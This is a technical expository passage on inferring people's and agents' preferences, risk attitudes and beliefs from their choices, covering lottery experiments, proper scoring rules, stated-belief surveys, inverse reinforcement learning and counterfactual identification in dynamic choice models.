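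Sung and Wincelberg prove that such reversals always occur somewhere when two people have different power utilities or different exponential utilities, even if the amount of noise differs between the people and varies smoothly across pairs of lotteries. More generally, if A is more risk-averse than B, reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio of the utility curves' second derivatives, $u_B''(x)/u_A''(x)$, has no upper limit. For power utilities with parameters *a* > *b*, the ratio is $(b/a)\,x^{a-b}$, which grows without limit as the stakes rise. Some other families of curves, including certain mixtures of two exponentials, avoid the problem.

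The prediction is probably wrong about people. Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 experiment by Bruner in which more risk-averse participants chose the safer option more often. An observer who fits one of these models could therefore rank two people correctly at low stakes and wrongly at high stakes. A soft-max agent with a power or exponential utility has the same flaw, so the problem also affects inverse reinforcement learning.

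A change in noise can also undermine the comparison of environments. We could identify the courier's weights from the roadworks only because we assumed that the noise stayed the same. Suppose the roadworks make the courier pay more attention, so that the noise halves. The money-lover's lead of 1 for the highway then gives odds of four to one instead of two to one, so the courier takes the highway 80 per cent of the time, as the danger-lover with unchanged noise would.

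Chen and Liu estimate the noise and the utility curve together without choosing a formula for the curve. Roughly speaking, one can infer the curve from pairs in which a person is equally likely to choose either lottery, and the noise from how quickly the choice becomes one-sided as one lottery improves. They prove that the estimates approach the true values if the lotteries are varied enough. But they assume a particular distribution for the noise, and they assume that the curve is concave and therefore that everyone is risk-averse.

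### How well any one model fits

Goeree and García-Pola tested concavity directly with 72 participants. Each participant saw six lotteries over the four prizes in the price list ($1, $16, $21 and $38.50) and compared each one with two riskier lotteries that had the same average. The first riskier lottery moved all the probability of winning $16 to the prizes on either side, a quarter of it to $1 and three quarters to $21. The second moved all the probability of winning $21, seven ninths of it to $16 and two ninths to $38.50. Anyone who maximises expected utility with a concave curve prefers the original lottery in both comparisons.

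Participants preferred the original lottery both times in 29.6 per cent of cases, barely more than the 25 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. Yet 69.4 per cent of them made five or more safe choices on the price list and so looked risk-averse. This group preferred the original lottery both times in 29.7 per cent of cases, so the researchers could infer nothing about concavity from the number of safe choices.

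The price list can mismeasure a person's risk attitude. Suppose someone's utilities for the prizes are 0, 0.60, 0.65 and 1. This person makes six safe choices, so the standard formula classifies them as clearly risk-averse. But their utility curve gets steeper again above $21, and they would accept the riskier lottery that replaces $21 with a mixture of $16 and $38.50, a trade the price list doesn't include.

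Only two of the 72 participants gave the same pair of answers in all six cases, as expected utility requires. Noise could explain much of this. If people repeat a choice 75 to 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent and equally likely on every question, then only 15 to 36 per cent of expected-utility maximisers, or 11 to 26 people out of 72, would make all 12 choices without error. Two is still far fewer, although some of the lotteries were so similar that errors were probably more common than usual.

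Noise is a less convincing explanation for the lack of concavity. The 16 most consistent participants chose the original lottery twice in 25 per cent of cases. Participants as a whole chose the original lottery in 66 per cent of comparisons with the lottery that removed the $16 prize, but in only 49 per cent of comparisons with the one that removed the $21 prize. If most people had concave curves and chose their preferred option more often than not, both figures should be above half.

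Goeree and García-Pola conclude that most people's utility curves are neither concave nor convex, but distorted probabilities could also explain the choices. In three of the six cases, the original lottery had no chance of paying $38.50, while the alternative that removed the $21 prize had a chance of between 2 and 14 per cent. Where that chance was 2 per cent, a person with square-root utility should narrowly prefer the original. If they treat the chance as 4 per cent, and the chance of $16 as 2 points lower than it is, they choose the alternative. The test would then classify their utility as not concave, although it is.

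## What stated beliefs add

Nobody can announce the odds of a blocked road the way an experimenter announces the odds of a lottery, but the observer can ask people what they think those odds are. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that economists should routinely ask people for their beliefs as percentages, then fit preferences to their choices, taking the stated percentages as given. This works even if people are wrong about the world, as long as they report their beliefs accurately.

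The traveller took the main road on four mornings in five, which fixes only the product of the believed chance of a block, *b*, and the minutes at stake, 60 + *k*. That product is 12, so if the utility curve is straight, asking the traveller for *b* is enough to determine the weight on hold-ups.

| Stated chance of a block | Hold-up weight *k* that fits the choices |
|---|---|
| 5% | 180 |
| 10% | 60 |
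| 15% | 20 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 40% | −30 |

If a traveller correctly puts the chance of a hold-up at 10 per cent, a mistaken belief can't explain the choice. But trade-off weights or risk attitude still could, because a traveller who dislikes hold-ups as such and one who doesn't, but judges a trip by the square of its minutes, would both say 10 per cent and take the same road.

Sometimes even a perfectly accurate answer doesn't help. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski compares a selfish proposer, who maximises their own expected payoff, with a fair-minded one, who maximises the expected product of the two payoffs. With $10 to divide, they make these offers:

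| Believed chance that the responder accepts | Selfish offer | Fair-minded offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 50% at $0 to 100% at $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| The offer divided by what the proposer keeps, up to 100% | $5 | $5 |
| The offer as a share of the $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, which is $5. If one of these four states the first belief, the observer can tell that they are fair-minded, and if they state the third, that they are selfish. Both kinds of proposer offer $5 under the second belief, so the observer would need to see a different choice to tell them apart.

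### Stated beliefs compared with correct ones

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, ran this game with 377 proposers and 335 responders from a representative Dutch panel. Proposers divided 10 euros in one of eight ways, none exactly equal, and then said how many people out of 100 they thought would accept each offer. Bellemare and colleagues used two models to estimate how much people dislike unequal outcomes. One used the stated beliefs, adjusted for reporting errors, and the other assumed that every proposer knew the actual acceptance rates.

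The second model fitted the offers of people under 35 much worse. It overpredicted offers of 1.50 euros by almost 11 percentage points and underpredicted offers near the equal split. The estimates based on stated beliefs also suggested that each extra euro of disadvantage bothered people less than the one before, but there was no significant evidence of this with assumed beliefs.

A better fit alone would be weak evidence, because a model that lets beliefs vary has more freedom to fit. But Bellemare and colleagues also ran a dictator game with other members of the panel. The responder has to accept in that game, so offers depend only on preferences, not on beliefs about acceptance. The model that used stated beliefs correctly predicted that the most common offer would be 4.50 euros. The model that assumed correct beliefs predicted that 67 per cent of people would offer nothing and almost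 nobody would offer 4.50. It probably attributed too many fair offers in the first game to fear of rejection, and so made people look more selfish than they were.

Families in New Haven, Connecticut, apply to high schools by ranking them on a form, and the district favours applicants who ranked a school higher. A family whose favourite school is oversubscribed may therefore do better to put its second choice first. Here too, an observer who sees only the form can't tell whether a family likes its top-ranked school best or thinks it is unlikely to get into its favourite.

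In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2018) surveyed 417 households about their favourite schools and their chances of admission under hypothetical applications. The stated chances were off by 37 percentage points on average. Families also underestimated how much they would lose by ranking a school lower.

Kapor and colleagues then estimated how much families valued each school, in miles of travel, and used the estimates to evaluate a switch to deferred acceptance, an admissions system in which a family does best by listing schools in its true order of preference. When the model included the survey answers, the switch was worth as much to the average family as a trip 3.9 miles shorter. The model estimated a loss equivalent to a trip 1.8 miles longer when it left out the survey and assumed that families' beliefs were correct.

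This reversal doesn't show how far the assumption distorted the estimated preferences. Assuming correct beliefs also rules out mistakes by families under the old system, so the switch can't benefit them by preventing those mistakes. This matters a great deal here because Kapor and colleagues calculate that giving families accurate beliefs under the old system would be worth 4.5 miles, slightly more than the switch.

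The new system also suits this kind of forecast because families don't need to know their chances to apply well. Manski warns that prediction is harder when a policy may change people's beliefs in ways that aren't obvious, because the forecaster then has to understand how people form them.

### Paying for honest answers

Bellemare and colleagues did not pay people for accurate predictions, and they cite two studies in which payment made no significant difference to the answers. Still, people may exaggerate or answer without much thought, so experimenters often use a scoring rule, which sets a payment based on the stated probability and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the highest expected payment.

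The best-known example is the quadratic rule. Suppose the traveller states a probability $r$ that the short cut is blocked. The experimenter pays $100\,[1-(1-r)^2]$ euros if it is blocked and $100\,[1-r^2]$ if it is clear. If the traveller's belief is $p$, the expected payment is

$$100\,\big\{p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2]\big\} = 100\,\big[1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2\big]$$

Only the last term depends on the answer. It is a penalty that disappears when $r = p$, so a risk-neutral person should answer honestly.

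A risk-averse person should not. The honest answer pays much more in one case than in the other, and moving towards one half narrows the gap. Suppose the traveller believes the chance of a block is 10 per cent and has square-root utility for money:

| Answer | Euros if clear | Euros if blocked | Average payment | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0 | 19.0 | 91.0 | 9.39 |
| 17% | 97.1 | 31.1 | 90.5 | 9.43 |
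| 50% | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 8.66 |

The best answer for this traveller is about 17 per cent. Someone with the same utility who believed 30 per cent would report 35 per cent, and someone who believed 90 per cent would report 83 per cent. Only people whose beliefs were 0, 50 or 100 per cent would report them unchanged.

The distortion also affects the inferred preferences. If this traveller is risk-neutral about minutes and has a hold-up weight of 60, an observer who accepts the 17 per cent figure will infer a weight of about 11.

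One correction is to reward answers with a chance of winning a fixed prize. An answer of 10 per cent then earns a 99 per cent chance of the prize if the road is clear and a 19 per cent chance if it is blocked. The only outcomes are winning and not winning the prize, so expected utility rises in a straight line with the overall chance of winning, whatever the shape of the traveller's utility curve. An honest answer maximises that chance. The method requires the traveller to combine the chance of a block with the chance of the prize correctly, but the racetrack data suggest that people often treat the stages of a gamble separately.

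The other correction is to accept a distorted answer and then undo the distortion. *Estimating subjective probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2014) estimates people's risk attitudes and beliefs together, using an experiment with real money. If choices between lotteries with known odds show that the traveller has square-root utility, the observer can work backwards from an answer of 17 per cent to a belief of about 10 per cent. *Inferring beliefs as subjectively imprecise probabilities* (Andersen and others, 2011) replaces the stated probability with a series of bets, and estimates a spread of possible beliefs for a person instead of a single number.

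Working backwards from stated answers to beliefs requires a theory of risk attitude. In a 2010 version of their paper, Andersen and colleagues corrected the answers under expected utility and again under a theory with probability weighting, and both corrections made a significant difference. But the two corrections may yield different beliefs. If the observer can't separate a curved utility from distorted probabilities using lottery choices, they can't use those choices to decide which correction to apply.

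### When the person has a stake in the event

Neither correction works if money is worth more to the person in one state than in the other. Take the wife who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10 per cent chance of recovering, and who would value money twice as much if he did. Paying her in chances of a prize doesn't help, because the prize itself is worth more to her if he recovers. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the two values, she maximises

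$$\lambda p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2]$$

and her best answer is

$$r = \frac{\lambda p}{\lambda p + 1 - p}$$

With $p$ = 0.1 and $\lambda$ = 2, her answer is 18 per cent, the same figure that her ordinary bets imply. Answering under a scoring rule amounts to choosing one bet from a menu, so the rescaling of probabilities and utilities that hid her belief when she made ordinary bets also hides it here.

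*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) reviews earlier remedies. One lets the payments grow without limit, so they must be either unaffordably large or hypothetical. Another measures the person's stake in the outcome and corrects for it, but this works only if the stake is equivalent to a hidden payment, which rules out stakes such as a wife's love for her husband. A third tracks how choices change as the person receives different information, which may require a lot of data.

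Tsakas proposes asking about something else, a proxy in which the person has no stake once the outcome is known. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial without knowing it, and his wife knows only that he had an even chance of getting the placebo. The experimenter asks her two questions:

- If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the placebo?
- If he doesn't recover, how likely is it that he had the placebo?

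She is paid for the first answer only if he recovers, and for the second only if he doesn't. Within each question, money is therefore always worth the same to her, so an ordinary scoring rule works.

Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10 to 30 per cent. Her honest answers are 25 per cent and 56.25 per cent. If $x$ is her overall probability that he recovers, the two answers must average out to the known chance of a placebo:

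$$0.25\,x + 0.5625\,(1-x) = 0.5$$

This gives $x$ = 0.2. The chance that he both had the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, or 10 per cent, which is her belief about his recovery without the drug. Her ordinary bets imply a probability of 18 per cent, so money must be worth twice as much to her if he recovers, and the method identifies this stake as well as her belief.

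It assumes that the drug has no side effects she would care about and that she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Tsakas notes in the 2022 paper that an experimenter could relax the second assumption by collecting other data on how people update. The proxy could also be a doctor's prediction or, for the traveller, a traffic forecast, provided it has an even chance of being worthless.

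Tsakas compares a proxy to an instrumental variable, which statisticians use to replace an implausible assumption with a more plausible one. Like instruments, proxies work badly when they are only weakly related to the variable of interest. If the wife thinks the drug would raise the chance of recovery only to 12 per cent, her two answers are almost the same, so even slight rounding makes the calculation unreliable.

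| | Drug raises the chance to 30% | Drug raises the chance to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of placebo if he recovers | 25% | 45.5% |
| Chance of placebo if he doesn't | 56.25% | 50.6% |
| Belief inferred from exact answers | 10% | 10% |
| Belief inferred from answers rounded to the nearest 5% | 8% | 0% |

A more limited method establishes only whether a stated belief is too high or too low. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) gives the example of Democrats and Republicans, who usually state very different chances that the Democratic candidate will win the next election. They may really disagree, or their stakes in the result may distort their answers.

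The experimenter first asks a Democrat for the probability, paying in chances of a prize. The Democrat then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation. Let the donation raise the believed chance of a Democratic win from $\mu$ to $\hat\mu$, and let the prize add $v_1$ to the person's utility if the Democrat wins and $v_0$ otherwise. The first coin toss is better by

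$$\tfrac12\,(\hat\mu - \mu)(v_1 - v_0)$$

Since the donation helps the candidate, the first coin toss is better exactly when the prize is worth more after a Democratic win, which is also when the stated probability is too high. For example, if the prize is worth 1.5 times as much after a win, a Democrat who believes the chance of a win is 50 per cent will state 60 per cent and choose the first coin toss. The size of $\hat\mu - \mu$ doesn't matter, so the experimenter needs to know only that the donation helps. A liking for the donation itself doesn't matter either, as long as it is separate from the value of the prize, because both coin tosses lead to a donation half the time. With this one extra choice, the experimenter can learn whether political disagreement is partly exaggeration, but not how far the stated probability is from the belief.

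### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

Even an honest answer may be imprecise. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reports that people consistently give too many answers of 0, 50 and 100 per cent. Some people who say 50 may mean that they have no idea. Manski suggests letting people give a range, so that someone with no idea can say "0 to 100 per cent".

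Rounding matters more for the inferred preferences than for the person answering. Under the quadratic rule, a traveller who rounds 12 per cent down to 10 loses 4 cents on average, but the observer infers a hold-up weight of 60 instead of 40.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. Bellemare and colleagues asked some proposers how many people would accept each offer and others how many would reject it. The first group's answers implied lower acceptance rates, especially for offers far from the equal split. Both groups had made their offers before they saw these questions, so the wording can't have affected those offers. Bellemare and colleagues assumed that the true beliefs lay midway between the two versions, which is reasonable but hard to check.

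Some stated beliefs are hard to take literally. Manski cites a survey in which American 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20 per cent on average, when the actual rate was 0.4 per cent. But the same teenagers gave largely sensible answers about school, work and other events. Older people's answers about survival are also informative. In a large survey of Americans in their fifties and early sixties, those who died within two years had given themselves a 45 per cent chance of reaching 75, compared with 65 per cent for those who survived.

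People's stated beliefs can be informative without being the beliefs behind their choices. The New Haven data provide some of the best evidence that the two kinds of belief are linked. Among families with the same true chances, the most optimistic quarter were 17 percentage points more likely than the least optimistic quarter to put their favourite school first. Among families with the same stated chances, the true chances didn't predict whether they put it first. We would expect these results if families act on their stated beliefs, but also if they first decide where to apply and then convince themselves that their chances are good.

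Changing people's beliefs and seeing how their choices respond is a better test. In *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception*, Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025) studied 584 women in Mozambique who were married or living with a partner and didn't want a child within two years. For each method of contraception they knew, and for using none, the women estimated the chances of pregnancy, side effects and their partner's approval. They did this by placing up to 20 dried beans on a grid, with 20 meaning certainty, after practising on everyday events such as going to the market. Miller and colleagues used these answers and the women's actual choices to estimate how much each consequence mattered to them.

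At the end of the interview, the women learned that 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Those who had estimated their own risk below this figure raised their estimate by 23.5 percentage points on average, and the share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. The model, estimated from the earlier choices, predicted that such a change in beliefs would raise actual use by 4.8 points.

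The close match supports the idea that women act on the risk they state, and it doesn't depend on comparing optimistic people with pessimistic ones. However, the experiment measured intentions a few minutes later, not actual use. The women might also have wanted to please the interviewer, although a test for this found no sign of it among those who had underestimated the risk.

Women who had overestimated the risk lowered their estimates but not their intentions. This is only weak evidence against a model in which intentions follow beliefs in both directions, because their estimates could fall by at most 15 points, from 100 to 85 per cent. Under that model, even a 15-point fall would lower use by only about 3 points.

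The women's beliefs about how well each method works are harder to interpret. Most women greatly underestimated how effective hormonal methods are, yet they were not significantly more likely to choose a method they considered more effective. The model therefore predicts that correcting these beliefs would have almost no effect. That may be true if women choose mainly by side effects and their partner's approval, which did predict their choices. But the estimated weight on effectiveness could also be close to zero because the beans measured their beliefs poorly, even if women do care about effectiveness.

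## The errors that follow from the wrong explanation

Choosing the wrong explanation is often harmless. Suppose a café owner on the main road wants to know how often the traveller will drive past. The owner can predict that this will happen on four mornings in five without knowing whether the traveller avoids the short cut because of a hatred of hold-ups, a dislike of risk or a false belief. All three explanations give the same forecast as long as the roads, the odds and the traveller stay the same.

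An imitator doesn't need to explain behaviour to copy it in an unchanged environment. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* notes that an imitator can learn the policy directly, without inferring a utility curve.

The choice of explanation matters once the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot. One method trained the robot until a neural network could no longer distinguish its movements from an expert's. The learned reward depended on how the robot's body worked during training, and the robot failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A related method learned potential shaping as a separate term and discarded it. The robot then learned to crawl using the remaining reward. This second method is guaranteed to separate the reward from the shaping term exactly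 only if every action's outcome is certain and the reward depends only on the state.

### Utility curves that stop agreeing

Lazzati and Metelli prove four results about what can go wrong even when the observer knows the reward and the odds and must infer only the utility curve. To prove each one, they construct two curves that fit the same behaviour.

In the first case, action 1 gives totals of 0, ¼, ¾ and 1 with equal probability, and action 2 gives ¼ or ¾ with equal probability. The agent takes action 1, which is optimal whenever $U(1) \ge U(¼) + U(¾)$. Utility curves A and B both assign 0 to a total of 0, 0.01 to ¼ and 1.99 to 1. They differ only at ¾, which is worth 0.02 on A and 0.99 on B. Action 2 is then changed to give 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

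| | Action 1 | Action 2, old odds | Action 2, new odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility on curve A | 0.505 | 0.015 | 0.597 |
| Average utility on curve B | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.597 |

An agent with curve A now switches to action 2, and one with curve B doesn't. No policy is optimal for both.

The second proof changes the rewards instead of the odds. Its two curves differ only in the value of a total of 1, which is 0.9 on one and 0.8 on the other. After the change, the first agent prefers action 2 by 0.81 to 0.80, and the second prefers action 1 by 0.80 to 0.72. Again no policy is optimal for both. But confusing the two agents would lower the first's value by only 0.01 and the second's by 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 2, so wrongly predicting what someone will do doesn't always lead to a large loss.

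The third result is that an imitator trained on the wrong curve can do much worse than the agent it imitates. The agent can have a sure ½, a 9 per cent chance of 1, or nothing, and it takes the sure ½. On one curve, ½ is worth 0.1 and 1 is worth about 1.11, so the gamble is exactly as good as the sure ½. On the other, ½ is worth 1.099 and 1 is worth 1.1, so the gamble is worth only 0.099. An imitator trained to maximise the first curve might gamble every time. If the agent's true curve is the second, the imitator falls short of the agent by a full unit, which is half the scale. Copying the agent's actions would have avoided the error, because the agent never gambled.

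The last proof involves no chance. The agent can have a total of 0, 1 or 2 and takes 2. A total of 2 is worth 2, but a total of 1 could be worth 0.1 or 1.1. If 2 is no longer available, the observer can predict that the agent will take 1, but not whether the agent will lose 1.9 or 0.9 in value.

These results show that such mistakes can happen, but not how often, because Lazzati and Metelli chose the curves to illustrate them. At least one curve in each pair isn't concave, so an observer who allowed only concave curves would avoid these particular mistakes. But the lottery experiments gave little evidence that most people's curves are concave.

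### Predictions that survive

Some predictions about new circumstances are correct even when the observer has the wrong reward. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out which ones in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. A counterfactual is a prediction of what agents would do under some change, such as a new subsidy, and it is identified if every model that fits the observed behaviour gives the same prediction.

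The simplest case is a change that adds a known amount $g(s,a)$ to the reward. For soft-max agents with known beliefs, the candidate rewards differ only by potential shaping, and

$$r_h(s,a) + g(s,a) = \big[r(s,a) + g(s,a)\big] + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The right-hand side is the new true reward with the same potential as before, so the observer's candidate still predicts the right policy. Each state's value is too low by $h(s)$ both before and after the change, so the observer also gets the change in welfare right. For the same reason, the observer gets both right when an action is removed, if the remaining actions keep their transition probabilities.

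With a percentage change, the potential terms no longer cancel, because cutting one action's reward by 10 per cent also cuts that action's share of those terms by 10 per cent. Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market where demand varies. The firm pays a cost to enter, pays a fixed cost while active and recovers a scrap value when it leaves. Economists can't determine all three from the firm's behaviour, and data on scrap values are rare, so they usually set one of the three to zero.

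| | True firm | Model with no scrap value | Model with no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entry when demand is low | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| The same after a subsidy of 0.9 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The same after a 10% cut in the entry cost | 80% | 73% | 99.8% |
| Gain to the firm from the 10% cut | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

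The true firm's entry cost is 9, so a subsidy of 0.9 and a 10 per cent cut are the same policy. Both wrong models predict the effect of the subsidy exactly, but they get the percentage cut wrong. The model with no scrap value has a negative entry cost, so it predicts that a 10 per cent cut will make entry slightly less attractive, when it actually makes entry more attractive. The model with no fixed cost predicts that the firm will repeatedly enter and leave the market to exploit the cheaper entry.

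A change in transition probabilities usually makes the prediction wrong too, as the roadworks did for the courier. But when demand becomes equally likely to be high, medium or low in every period, all three models correctly predict an 87 per cent chance of entry. The firm can't influence demand, and the economist already knows from price data how demand affects profit. The unknown costs don't depend on demand, so they don't affect this prediction.

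The known amount must be in units of reward. A firm's reward is its profit, so a cash subsidy qualifies. A courier's reward may depend only partly on money, and then a cash bonus isn't a known amount. Here is how often two couriers who both take the highway 80 per cent of the time would take it after three changes:

| Change to the highway | Likes money, dislikes danger (1, −2) | Indifferent to money, enjoys danger (0, 2) |
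|---|---|---|
| Its reward rises by 1 | 89% | 89% |
| It pays 1 more in money | 89% | 80% |
| A crash barrier halves its danger | 89% | 67% |

A range may be enough when the observer can't predict a single number. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the tightest possible bounds on behaviour and average welfare after a change. In the crash barrier example, every pair of weights on the line 4*m* + *w* = 2 gives the highway a new lead of 2 − *w*/2. An observer who assumes only that the courier doesn't enjoy danger (*w* ≤ 0) can conclude that this lead is at least 2, so the barrier won't reduce highway use.

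Welfare is harder to predict than behaviour. If every reward doubles while the noise stays the same, both couriers take the highway 94 per cent of the time. But for a courier who starts on time, the value of the job rises by 8.5 with the first pair of weights and by 3.5 with the second. An observer who can't tell which pair a courier has would correctly predict how often the courier takes the highway, but wouldn't know how much the courier gained.

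Kalouptsidi and colleagues also found the problem in real data on American farmland. An earlier model of when farmers plant crops had assumed that leaving a field unplanted brings no cost or benefit beyond the measured returns. Kalouptsidi and colleagues replaced this assumption with data on land sales, treating the price of a field as its value to the owner, which supplies the one number per state that farmers' choices cannot determine. They estimated that taking a field out of crops costs about $2,400 an acre on average, and a statistical test rejected the old assumption.

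The two models predict the same increase in planted land if crops became permanently more profitable, but opposite responses to a higher cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause. The new model is more believable because it uses more evidence, although it relies on sale prices matching what the land is worth to its owners.

### When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent decides. In practice every behavioural model is at least slightly wrong, and Skalse and Abate ask whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred reward.

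The earlier formula for the change in reward that offsets a change in beliefs partly explains the errors that follow from mistaken beliefs. If the observer has the state values right, the error in the inferred reward is the mistake in the probabilities multiplied by what is at stake, so a tiny mistake about the chance of a disaster can cause a large error. Suppose a driver thinks the chance of a crash on a mountain road is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000, and a crash is as bad as 10,000 extra minutes. The driver will accept a detour of up to 10 minutes. An observer who assumes the driver knows the odds concludes that a crash is as bad as 100,000 minutes. On a road where the chance really is 1 in 1,000, this observer would recommend a detour of up to 100 minutes to someone who would accept only 10.

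The state values may be wrong as well, which can make the prediction errors much larger. Suppose the highway raises the courier's chance of being on time by 0.45 and the observer thinks it is 0.5. The courier has weights of 1 and −2, so the highway's lead is 1.9 and the observer concludes that 4*m* + *w* = 1.9. The true weights give 2, which is only 0.1 away. But weights of 20 and −78.1 satisfy the equation exactly, and a courier with those weights would slightly prefer the lane at the true probabilities. An observer with the right probabilities could choose any weights that fit the observed lead and still predict behaviour in that environment. If the probabilities are slightly wrong, the prediction can be off by any amount unless something limits the size of the weights.

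Short-sightedness causes similar errors. If the courier ignores future deliveries, the highway's lead is 3 − 2 = 1. Suppose the observer knows that the money weight is 1 but assumes the usual discount factor of ½. The observer then expects better punctuality to add another 1 to the highway's lead, and explains the missing 1 with a danger weight of −3 instead of −2. Assuming a discount factor of ¼ gives −2.5, and assuming zero gives the correct −2.

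This agrees with Chan and colleagues (2021), who tested reward inference with many models from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the models improve.

Correcting only one part of a model can make the inferred weights less accurate. For example, a courier has a discount factor of ¼ and believes that the highway always leads to an on-time start and the lane never does. An observer wrongly assumes that the discount factor is ½ and that the courier's beliefs are correct. Relative to those assumptions, the short-sightedness halves the future gain and the exaggerated belief doubles it, so the two errors cancel and the observer infers the right danger weight by luck. An observer who corrects the discount factor but not the belief infers a wrong weight of −1.5.

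Observers can also be wrong about what the agent was able to do. If the traveller's van is too tall for a bridge on the short cut, taking the main road reveals nothing about hold-ups, risk or beliefs. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that mistakes about the available options are sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

### Predicting an agent with unknown beliefs

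An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds for this case, with AI systems in mind. They assume that the agent maximises the average of a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed, but its beliefs about anything else could be wrong.

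In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Two in every five patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of them and for one of the other three, while treatment 0 works for one patient in each group. The AI therefore prefers treatment 1. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how either treatment works on the other three patients when their blood pressure is good, so the AI may believe anything about its effect on them.

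| | Successes among the two already in good condition | Believed successes among the other three | Believed total out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Treatment 0 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 |

The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The AI may think treatment 1 is better by four patients in five, or worse by two in five.

The general rule follows the same logic. If a change fixes some variable at the value $z$, and the outcome is either success or failure, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

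$$P_d(\text{success}, z) \;>\; P_{d^*}(\text{success}, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

The left side is the success rate of $d$ if it fails in every unseen case, and the right side is the success rate of $d^*$ if it succeeds in all of them. If nine in ten patients already had good blood pressure, only a tenth of the cases would be unseen. A treatment whose successes in the seen cases made up 75 per cent of all patients would certainly beat one whose successes there made up 45 per cent, because the second could succeed for at most 55 per cent overall.

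When the inequality fails for every alternative, Bellot and colleagues can construct two sets of beliefs that fit all the observed behaviour, one that makes $d^*$ the best choice and one that doesn't, so a cleverer analysis of the same data can't do better. The bound is still useful for safety, because ruling out one dangerous decision may be enough even if several harmless ones remain possible. But it assumes the agent's utility is known. If the trade-off weights or the attitude to risk is also uncertain, the observer can rule out fewer decisions, or at best the same ones.

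### Three ways to help the traveller

The wrong explanation can also lead to the wrong kind of help. Suppose a town wants the traveller to use the short cut, and considers three measures:

- A sign gives the true chance of a block, one in ten, and the traveller believes it.
- A new layout lets drivers escape when something blocks the road. The trip takes 23 minutes when the road is clear and 53 when it is blocked, so it still averages 26, and being stuck is as unpleasant as before.
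- A signposted diversion keeps traffic moving round a block. The trip still takes 80 minutes on those mornings, but there is no hold-up.

We can compare their effects on the three travellers who now use the short cut on one morning in five. The first has a hold-up weight of 60, the second squares the minutes and divides by 50, and the third thinks the chance of a block is one in five.

| Share of mornings on the short cut | Hates hold-ups | Dislikes risk | Overestimates the odds |
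|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Accurate odds | 20% | 20% | 94% |
| Escape route | 20% | 88% | 67% |
| Moving diversion | 94% | 20% | 20% |

Each measure is best for one traveller. The first two learn nothing new from the sign. The diversion removes the only thing the first traveller minds besides lost time, but it doesn't change the travel time, which is all the other two care about.

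The escape route suits the traveller who dislikes risk because it reduces the delay on bad mornings, though it adds three minutes to every trip. It also attracts the mistaken traveller, who thinks it saves 30 minutes on one morning in five and is therefore worth the extra time. This traveller's average journey falls from 29.2 minutes to 27.3 because they use the main road less. The sign would reduce it to 26.2 and would probably cost much less. If the escape route succeeded, the town might still wrongly conclude that people had been avoiding risk.

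Mistakes do more harm when an assistant chooses the road itself. The next table uses the true odds to show, for each traveller and each road, the guaranteed journey that the traveller would find equally bad.

| | Short cut | Main road |
|---|---|---|
| Hates hold-ups | 32 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Dislikes risk | 31.6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Overestimates the odds | 26 minutes | 30 minutes |

An assistant that attributes the choice to a false belief sends every traveller down the short cut, which makes the first two worse off. An assistant that treats the choice as correct keeps the mistaken traveller on the main road, which wastes four minutes every morning. If the only possible explanations are a false belief and a hatred of hold-ups, the short cut is the better choice when the assistant puts the probability of a false belief above one third, because it gains four minutes if the traveller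 is mistaken and loses two if the traveller hates hold-ups.

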